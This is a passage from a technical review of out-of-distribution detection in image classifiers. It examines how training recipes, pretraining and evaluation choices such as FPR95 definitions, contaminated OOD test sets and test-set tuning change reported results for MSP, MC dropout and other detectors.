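| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% | 44.8% | 72.1% | 58.2% |

Retraining the last layer with AugDelete restored the maximum logit's AUROC and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the maximum logit's FPR95 was still ten points worse than with v1. KNN's results stayed the same because it uses the features, which AugDelete does not change. NNGuide regained only about half the performance it had lost, so retraining the last layer does not undo all the damage.

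Xiong and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage during training. RegMixup, an earlier method, adds the MixUp loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it, so the network still trains on unblended images. Their own method, AugRevise, drops label smoothing and adds another loss that encourages higher logits on real images than on blends. For a blend with equal weights, this loss is lowest when the sum of the exponentials of the blend's logits is half the sum for the real image. AugRevise then retrains the last layer as AugDelete does.

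| Recipe, ImageNet-200 | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 87.0% | 46.9% |
| MixUp | 86.9% | 84.0% | 57.8% |
| RegMixup | 87.6% | 87.0% | 48.0% |
| All v2 techniques | 86.7% | 82.8% | 62.5% |
| All v2 techniques, last layer retrained | 86.7% | 85.6% | 51.9% |
| AugRevise | 87.7% | 87.9% | 41.7% |

RegMixup was more accurate than MixUp and didn't reduce AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues also found that RegMixup reduced AUROC much less than MixUp did on ImageNet, with an average of 88.1% against 84.1%. The two studies used different networks and detectors, so their agreement is good evidence that the way a training recipe uses blended images matters. AugRevise improved both accuracy and detection, so the two do not have to conflict.

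### MSP under different recipes

These studies contain fewer numerical results for MSP than for the maximum logit. Krumpl and colleagues plot MSP's results for every recipe but tabulate only the averages over all 21 detectors. As accuracy rose towards the original's level, MSP improved steeply, while KNN improved only modestly. MSP's average rank across the networks was in the lower part of the list of detectors.

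Xiong and colleagues report MSP results for a few training recipes. Each AUROC in the next table is the mean of the near and far OOD results, and the figures for standard training come from Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark. LogitNorm is a loss that rescales the logits to a fixed length during training.

| Recipe | ImageNet accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, ImageNet-200 | AUROC, ImageNet |
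|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 79.0% | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 78.3% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 79.9% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| LogitNorm | 76.5% | 80.0% | 87.9% | 83.1% |
| AugRevise | 77.7% | 82.5% | 87.9% | 84.8% |

On ImageNet, the training recipe raised MSP's AUROC by up to 4.2 points, with no change to the detector. This is as much as many new detectors gain over MSP, which is another reason to compute both scores on the same network.

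The gains do not transfer reliably between datasets. AugMix improved MSP by 1.5 points on ImageNet but worsened it by 0.7 on CIFAR-100. LogitNorm and AugRevise were designed to improve OOD detection, so their gains don't show how optimising a training recipe for accuracy alone affects detection.

### Do better classifiers detect better?

Krumpl and colleagues contrast their findings with the common belief that higher accuracy brings better detection. They cite Vaze and colleagues (2022), who found a significant correlation between accuracy on known classes and the ability to recognise unknown ones, and Galil and colleagues, who found such a correlation for MSP across their 525 ImageNet classifiers.

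Both findings can be correct because the earlier studies varied architecture and training at the same time. As an example with invented figures, suppose a small and a large network are each trained with both a standard recipe and a heavily regularised one.

| Network | Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Standard | 70% | 80% |
| Small | Regularised | 73% | 76% |
| Large | Standard | 78% | 88% |
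| Large | Regularised | 81% | 84% |

Across the four networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.6. But within each architecture, the more accurate version has the lower AUROC. The overall correlation is positive because the larger architecture is better at both classification and out-of-distribution detection, and this outweighs the effect of the training recipe.

The result also depends on the range of accuracies studied. A study whose networks are mostly less accurate than the original ResNet-50 would find that OOD detection improves with accuracy, while one limited to recent training recipes could find that it gets worse. Krumpl and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who reported a negative correlation on large datasets, but note that those networks came from a narrow set of methods that train on additional OOD images.

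Fixing the architecture makes the effect of the training recipe clearer, but doesn't show whether larger networks detect better under the same recipe. Xiong and colleagues report that the v2 weights were worse than v1 at detecting out-of-distribution inputs in several families of networks other than ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet and found higher accuracy without better detection, though four networks with four different recipes are too few to separate the causes.

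Someone choosing between two downloaded versions of the same network therefore cannot rely on accuracy. Galil and colleagues' result is more relevant to choosing among very different networks that will use MSP, but even there it is a tendency with many exceptions.

### Label noise

Wrong labels in the training data lower accuracy, so they can produce a positive correlation between accuracy and detection for much the same reason as adversarial training does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied wrong labels on small datasets in 2024. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the networks in that study had low to ordinary accuracy, the range in which detection still improves with accuracy. The study's finding is therefore compatible with detection getting worse at higher accuracies.

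Label noise can lower a network's confidence, as label smoothing does. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and nothing in the images reveals which, a network must assign about 80% probability to the correct class to predict the given labels well. But a network can also memorise individual wrong labels, whereas smoothing applies the same small correction to every image's label, so results for one may not hold for the other.

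### Pretraining

Networks can learn useful features before they learn the final classes. In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, out-of-distribution detection depended strongly on the method used to learn those features. DINO and SwAV, two self-supervised methods, both gave an accuracy of 75.3%, but their average AUROCs were 87.5% and 84.1%. Supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together, gave a higher accuracy of 77.4% but an AUROC of only 79.0%. DINO had the lowest average FPR95 of all 56 networks, at 40.2%, although its AUROC was below the original network's.

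Pretraining MoCo v3, another self-supervised method, for longer raised both its accuracy and its average AUROC. Accuracy was 69.0% after 100 epochs, 72.8% after 300 and 74.6% after 1,000, and average AUROC was 84.1%, 85.3% and 85.6%, respectively.

All these networks were trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison concerns the training method rather than the benefit of additional data. Pretraining on a larger collection may give a network more varied features, as Pearce and colleagues suggested for their EfficientNet. The larger collection may also contain objects that the benchmark later treats as unfamiliar, which is why Krumpl and colleagues excluded networks pretrained this way. A high AUROC after large-scale pretraining could be real and useful, but it doesn't necessarily show how the detector would handle objects that were also absent from pretraining.

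*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a fine-tuned, pretrained vision transformer. The study used four small or medium-sized image datasets and three training methods, with five seeds for each combination of network and method. The first method used ordinary cross-entropy plus a separate output that learns to predict confidence. The second learned confidence by letting the network mix the correct label into its answer. The third, Deep Gamblers, gave the network an option to abstain.

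They ranked 22 scores by AURC and AUGRC, which measure errors among the accepted inputs as the detector accepts a larger share of all inputs. They then used a rank test to find which scores were statistically tied with the best.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Scores based on probabilities, including MSP | Scores based on probabilities, including MSP |
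| Near OOD | Energy and maximum logit | No single family |
| More distant OOD | Mostly distances to class averages or boundaries | Mostly errors in reconstructing the features |

MSP detected errors well with both networks, but the best OOD scores differed between them. Only the transformer was pretrained, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to how tightly the training features cluster by class and how closely the last layer's weights align with the class averages. Both patterns were much stronger in VGG-13. Networks with more similar geometry also tended to have more similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

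The geometry also helped in choosing detectors. A model fitted to VGG-13 networks produced a shortlist of detectors for each ResNet-18, and the best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest fixed choice. But on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size. Testing detectors on the actual network is therefore safer than inferring the best one from its features.

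### Recipes and MC dropout

None of these three studies tested MC dropout as a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained networks with and without dropout but always switched it off when scoring images. Their matched comparisons linked the changes in geometry and detector ranking to the training method, not to dropout. These comparisons show how dropout during training affects scores from a single pass, but they didn't measure disagreement between passes.

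Galil and colleagues ran MC dropout on many ImageNet classifiers, but architecture and training recipe varied together, so their results do not isolate the recipe's effect on MC dropout. Ray's comparison does not isolate it either, because it used only one recipe for the dropout network.

Label smoothing would almost certainly change predictive entropy. With 1,000 classes and β = 0.1, a familiar image whose prediction matches its target perfectly has an entropy of about 1.01, compared with nearly zero under ordinary labels. Detection could change as a result, because nothing in training ensures that the entropy of unfamiliar images rises by the same amount.

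The effect on mutual information is harder to predict. A small change in the logits alters a probability of 90% far more than one of 99.9%, so smoothing could make the dropout passes disagree more on familiar images. But recipes that shorten the feature vectors may also reduce how far each dropout mask moves the logits. Which effect is larger could depend on the dropout rate and on which layers use dropout.

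A direct test would be to train the same dropout network with ordinary labels, label smoothing and MixUp, using several seeds for each. The researcher would compute MSP on every network with dropout off, and predictive entropy and mutual information with dropout on. Retraining the last layer, as in AugDelete, would then show whether that repair also works for MC dropout.

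## How do the test data and the scoring rules change the result?

Two researchers can apply the same score to the same trained network and still report different results if they count different ID images, use different OOD images or summarize the scores with different metrics. In the variance analysis by Krumpl and colleagues, the category of OOD images affected the results more than either the network or the detector alone.

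### Misclassified ID images

Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their ID inputs in two ways, as all test examples and as only the correctly classified ones. The choice affects the results for MSP because misclassified images tend to get low scores, which makes them hard to distinguish from OOD images.

AUROC compares random pairs of ID and OOD images. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the ID image in a pair is one it classifies correctly with probability a, and one it gets wrong with probability 1 − a. Therefore

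AUROC (all ID) = a × AUROC (correct ID) + (1 − a) × AUROC (incorrect ID)

Across the 56 networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested, MSP had an average AUROC of 90.72% when only correctly classified ID images counted and 67.70% when only misclassified ones did. With the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, the formula gives

0.7619 × 90.72 + 0.2381 × 67.70 = 85.2

Leaving out the errors would therefore add 5.5 points. At 95% accuracy, it would add about 1.2 points. These figures are only illustrative, because the two averages come from networks with different accuracies. The same calculation for KNN gives 87.9%, which agrees with its published overall average.

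The scoring rule can also change which detector scores best. The next table applies the same arithmetic to MSP, KNN and GRAM. Its last row counts misclassified ID images as inputs the detector should flag, and assumes equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

| Inputs to accept | Inputs to flag | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID | OOD | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| All ID | OOD | 85.2% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
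| Correctly classified ID | OOD and misclassified ID | 89.6% | 84.1% | 82.0% |

MSP is the best of the three under two of the rules and the worst under the other. A deployed detector can't identify which predictions are wrong, so leaving out the errors when scoring it is hard to justify. The rule in the last row suits an operator who wants to catch every unreliable prediction, whatever its cause.

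The printed results suggest that Hendrycks and Gimpel left out misclassified ID images, at least for CIFAR. They list the AUPR of a random detector, which equals the share of ID images in the test. Against Gaussian noise, this share is 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, although both datasets have 10,000 test images. With 10,000 noise images in each test, counting every ID image would give 50% for both. Counting only the correctly classified ones would give about 49% and 44%, much closer to the printed values. If leaving out the errors raised MSP's AUROC by as much on these networks as in the study by Krumpl and colleagues, it added about five points for CIFAR-100 and one for CIFAR-10.

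### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reverses the roles of the two classes. It sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs, then measures the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. The paper calls this FNR@95 and notes that a 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich calls the same quantity FPR@95 because it treats OOD as the positive class.

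In the earlier example with ID scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and OOD scores of 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, FPR95 was 50%. If OOD is the positive class instead, FPR95 is 75%, because flagging all four OOD inputs also flags three of the four ID inputs. AUROC is 75% either way.

The gap can be much wider. If ID scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the usual version gives 43% and the reversed version 90%. The usual version depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, while the reversed version depends on the highest-scoring OOD inputs.

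You can't tell which version a paper uses from the direction of its score. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, give high scores to OOD inputs but still set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the ID scores.

How a study averages its AUROCs also affects the result. For CIFAR-100, OpenOOD has two near and four far OOD datasets. One study found that averaging within each group first, and then across the two groups, changed some of its AUROCs by more than a point compared with weighting all six datasets equally. For MSP in OpenOOD, averaging by group gives 79.0%, and weighting the datasets equally gives 78.6%.

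### AUPR and rare inputs

AUPR depends on the proportion of ID to OOD inputs. In the MNIST tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel, MSP had an AUROC of 90% against Gaussian noise and 91% against all the OOD sets combined. AUPR with ID as the positive class fell from 90% to 76% in the combined test, because the share of ID images fell from 50% to 20%. With OOD as the positive class, AUPR rose from 91% to 98%.

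Whether MC dropout is better than MSP can depend on whether they are compared by AUPR or AUROC. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both methods on StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes containing unusual objects, and scored MC dropout by the variance between passes. The network classifies every pixel, and the detector has to flag the rare pixels that belong to unusual objects.

| Metric on StreetHazards | MSP | MC dropout |
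|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 87.7% | 69.9% |
| FPR95, with unusual pixels as the positive class | 33.7% | 79.4% |
| AUPR, with unusual pixels as the positive class | 6.6% | 7.5% |

MC dropout did slightly better on AUPR, which gives most weight to the pixels with the highest anomaly scores, but MSP did far better on AUROC, which weighs all pairs of pixels equally. An operator who can inspect only the few most suspicious cases might prefer MC dropout on this evidence, but one who needs to find nearly all the out-of-distribution cases should prefer MSP.

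The result also depended on the dataset. On BDD-Anomaly, another driving dataset, MC dropout beat MSP on all three metrics, with an AUROC of 90.8% compared to 87.7%.

### Familiar objects in OOD images

A test can also mark correct answers as mistakes if its OOD images contain objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet for objects from its 1,000 classes. Some of the overlap came from the labels, such as the category "hayfield" in the Places test set and the class "hay" in ImageNet. In other images, an object from an ImageNet class appeared incidentally, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

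If the OOD test images that contain familiar objects score like ordinary ID images, a detector ranks them correctly by the test's labels only half the time. If these images make up a percentage p of the OOD test set, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 100% − p/2. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| OOD test set | Images with familiar objects | AUROC of a perfect detector |
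|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70% |
| Species | 57.0% | 72% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79% |
| Test set of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% | 81% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 99% |

The actual limit may be somewhat higher, since an object half hidden in the background usually gets a lower score than one in the centre. With samples of 400, the larger percentages are also uncertain by about five points.

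These results affect some of the earlier findings. SSB-hard is one of the two near OOD datasets for ImageNet in OpenOOD, so MSP's near OOD AUROC of 76% partly depends on how that dataset's images were labelled. In the benchmark by Galil and colleagues, OOD classes with many familiar objects would tend to receive high confidence and so be placed in the hardest levels. Some of the near-chance detection at those levels may therefore come from images that the classifier recognised correctly.

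Some out-of-distribution test images also contain less obvious objects from the training classes, and these images penalise better networks more. In one image, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, which counted as a false positive. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success.

Test images that contain familiar objects can also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed these images from Species, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance to the nearest class average relative to the spread of the training features. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

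The definition behind these counts is open to dispute. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if it contains no object from a known class, even in the background. A researcher who labels images by their main subject would count the flying fox image as OOD despite the oranges, but would still have to remove the hayfield images because their main subject is a known class.

### A cleaned test set

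Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, and checked every image themselves. Many detectors still struggled to beat MSP consistently across networks. The Mahalanobis detector gave the best single result, with a pretrained vision transformer, but often did worse than other detectors on other networks. Only two methods improved on MSP's average FPR95 fairly consistently: a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance and a score based on the angle between an image's features and the class averages.

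The average doesn't show how widely results differ between classes. Even the best combination accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it classified as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for each class.

They also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, which any good detector should flag. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. But MSP accepted 60.5% of the images in another of these tests. A camera fault could produce a plain black image, so a detector that does best on photographs may not be the best choice for a working system.

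### Images chosen to fool one network

The images in ImageNet-O were selected because they fooled a ResNet-50, and every other network that Galil and colleagues tested did better on them. Selecting one network's mistakes can produce this gap even if the other networks are no better overall.

Suppose networks A and B each accept 20 out of 100 OOD images, with ten images accepted by both. On a test set made of the 20 images that A accepted, A accepts all 20 and B accepts ten. B's false positive rate on this set is half of A's, although the two networks had the same rate on the original 100 images.

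A low MSP result for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O is therefore weak evidence about MSP in general.

### Classes seen in pretraining

A network's pretraining data can also include the classes that the test treats as unknown. Several researchers reported, based on tests with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K made OOD detection almost trivial. Hendrycks and colleagues object that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. On Species, their dataset of organisms outside ImageNet-21K, MSP had a mean AUROC of 53.7% with a vision transformer, close to the 54.6% given earlier for a residual network.

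This comparison doesn't show how much the overlap helped, because the ID data changed too, from CIFAR to the many classes of ImageNet-21K. Species also overlaps with the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that its largest group, fungi, largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom" class.

They also checked directly whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K contains than with those it doesn't. They found no substantial difference, so the overlap doesn't necessarily explain why pretraining improves detection.

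### A trained class labelled as OOD

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a worse mistake, which made a detector look much weaker than it was. A test on scanned documents used the class "memo" as OOD data, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. A detector based on how features change when parts of the network are switched off had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, its AUROC rose to 91.1%. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

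The low figures were mostly correct, because the memos were similar to the training data. MSP was not tested here, but it would probably fail in the same way, because a classifier trained on memos should assign them high confidence.

Balachandran proposes a way to check, without retraining the network, whether the OOD class has leaked into the training data. It compares a simple classifier, trained with labels to separate the ID and "OOD" features, with detectors fitted only on ID data. If the classifier is almost perfect but the best detector has an AUROC below 65%, there may be a leak. In tests with known answers, the check found 18 of 20 leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases. These rates are rough because all 52 cases came from four trained networks.

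The mistake doesn't seem to be common in standard image benchmarks. Balachandran checked 24 combinations of trained networks and OOD datasets and got one alarm, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. It was a false alarm caused by the similarity of the two datasets.

### Learning to recognise the test set

Researchers sometimes fit or tune a detector on OOD images, then test it on other images from the same OOD dataset. Using separate images prevents the detector from memorising individual ones, but it can still learn what that dataset looks like. Lee and Kang measured how much of the apparent gain comes from learning the dataset's appearance.

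One study used 11 public ImageNet networks and trained six architectures on CIFAR-100. In the usual protocol, it fitted a detector on half of one OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. In the hold-out protocol, it fitted the detector on the remaining OOD datasets instead, so the test dataset was new to the detector. Both protocols used the same in-distribution images and the same test images.

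| What they fitted | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Linear score on 13 summary values | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear score on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The detector in the first row uses only ID data and compares an image's distance to the nearest class average with the variance of its distances to all the class averages. Under the usual protocol, fitting a linear score on all the features appeared to add 9.8 points on ImageNet, but the gain fell to 2.5 points on a new OOD dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1 points.

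Lee and Kang traced the problem to information about specific classes. If many images in one OOD dataset lie near the class "spider web", a fitted detector can learn to flag any image near that class. This works on the other half of the dataset but fails on a dataset whose images lie elsewhere. To test this explanation, they fitted a detector on each image's distances to all the classes, either in class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but hides which class each belongs to. Sorting reduced the gap between the two protocols from 8.3 points to 3.1 on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

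For a linear score, they also derived the size of the gap:

gap in separation = L × (1 − cos θ)

L is the distance between the average features of the OOD dataset and those of the ID data, relative to the features' spread. θ is the angle between that OOD dataset's direction and the average direction of the other OOD datasets. When L = 2, an angle of 60° reduces the separation from 2 to 1, which lowers AUROC from 92% to 76% if the scores are normally distributed. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973.

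MSP has nothing to fit, so this inflation doesn't affect it. The larger figures in the table also don't apply to most published post-hoc detectors, which tune only one or two settings. When Lee and Kang chose one constant on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD does, they found no inflation on either benchmark.

MC dropout has settings, including the dropout rate and the choice of score. A researcher who tries both predictive entropy and mutual information on the test images and reports the better result is tuning on the test set. In tests by Vernekar and colleagues, the choice between these two scores alone changed AUROC by more than 80 points on one dataset.

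### Testing the threshold too

AUROC needs no threshold, but a working detector does, and the OOD data available for choosing it may not resemble what arrives later. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a test with three datasets for this reason. For MSP, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the ID dataset.
2. Choose the MSP threshold that best separates held-out ID images from a first OOD dataset.
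3. Keep that threshold and measure accuracy on ID test images and a second OOD dataset, with equal weight for the two groups.
4. Repeat with other combinations of datasets and average the accuracies.

Suppose ID images score around 0.9 and the first OOD dataset around 0.3, so the researcher sets the threshold at 0.6. If the second OOD dataset scores around 0.7, the detector accepts all of it, and accuracy is 50%. AUROC would still be 100%, because every ID image scores higher than every OOD image.

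Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such experiments for each method. Their MC dropout score was the entropy of the average prediction over seven passes, and their deep ensemble had five networks. In Pearce and colleagues' compilation, average accuracy is 72.6% for softmax confidence, 72.8% for the ensemble and 73.5% for MC dropout, where guessing would give 50%.

The three results are within one point of each other, so neither the repeated passes nor the extra networks helped much under these conditions. MC dropout's 0.9-point lead may also come partly from using entropy, which often beats MSP even with a single pass. Because accuracy includes errors in choosing the threshold, it measures how well each score ranks the inputs less directly than AUROC does, but it better reflects how a detector might perform in use.

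### Rankings across dataset pairs

Tajwar and colleagues compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using one architecture and one training procedure. They ran the comparison with the full training set and again with 10% of it. The table shows the number of dataset pairs on which the first detector had the higher AUROC.

| Comparison | Full training data | 10% of the data |
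|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No detector won on every pair, and they conclude that none is inherently better than the others. That conclusion is too generous to MSP, which lost to both competitors on 14 of 16 pairs with full training data, although the counts don't show how large the differences were. The change with less training data supports their conclusion better. They attribute this change to the Mahalanobis detector needing many images to estimate how the features vary together.

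Using OOD images to choose the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis raised their wins over MSP on the smaller training sets, from 13 to 16 for ODIN and from seven to ten for Mahalanobis.

They also built two artificial datasets on which the classifier made no errors. In one, the OOD points lay far from both the ID points and the boundary between classes. MSP had an AUROC of 0% there, and a score based on the distance to the nearest training point had 100%. In the other, the OOD points lay near the boundary, close to a few stray ID points. MSP had an AUROC of 100% there, and the distance score had 32.5%. A researcher who chooses the OOD data could therefore make either kind of score look perfect.

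### What a study needs to report

Readers can compare a figure for MSP or MC dropout with another study's only if both studies state the following:

- The exact network code or weights file, the training recipe, any pretraining data and the accuracy on ID test images.
- The number of training seeds, with the result for each one.
- Which ID images count, and whether they include misclassified ones.
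- The version and size of each OOD dataset, how the images were resized, which images the researchers removed and whether anyone checked for familiar objects.
- The score itself, such as MSP or entropy, and the numerical precision of the stored outputs.
- For MC dropout, the dropout rate, the layers that use it, the number of passes, the score and the treatment of batch normalisation.
- The positive class for AUPR, the proportion of ID to OOD inputs, and whether the 95% in FPR95 refers to ID or OOD inputs.
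- Any OOD data used to choose a setting or a threshold.
- The result for each OOD dataset, and the way the averages weight them.

Lee and Kang list three ways in which their CIFAR data differ from the OpenOOD release, including a version of Tiny ImageNet that still contains duplicates, which few readers would guess from the dataset's name. If studies published every test image's score and source, and whether the classifier was right, readers could recalculate AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 under whichever rule they need.
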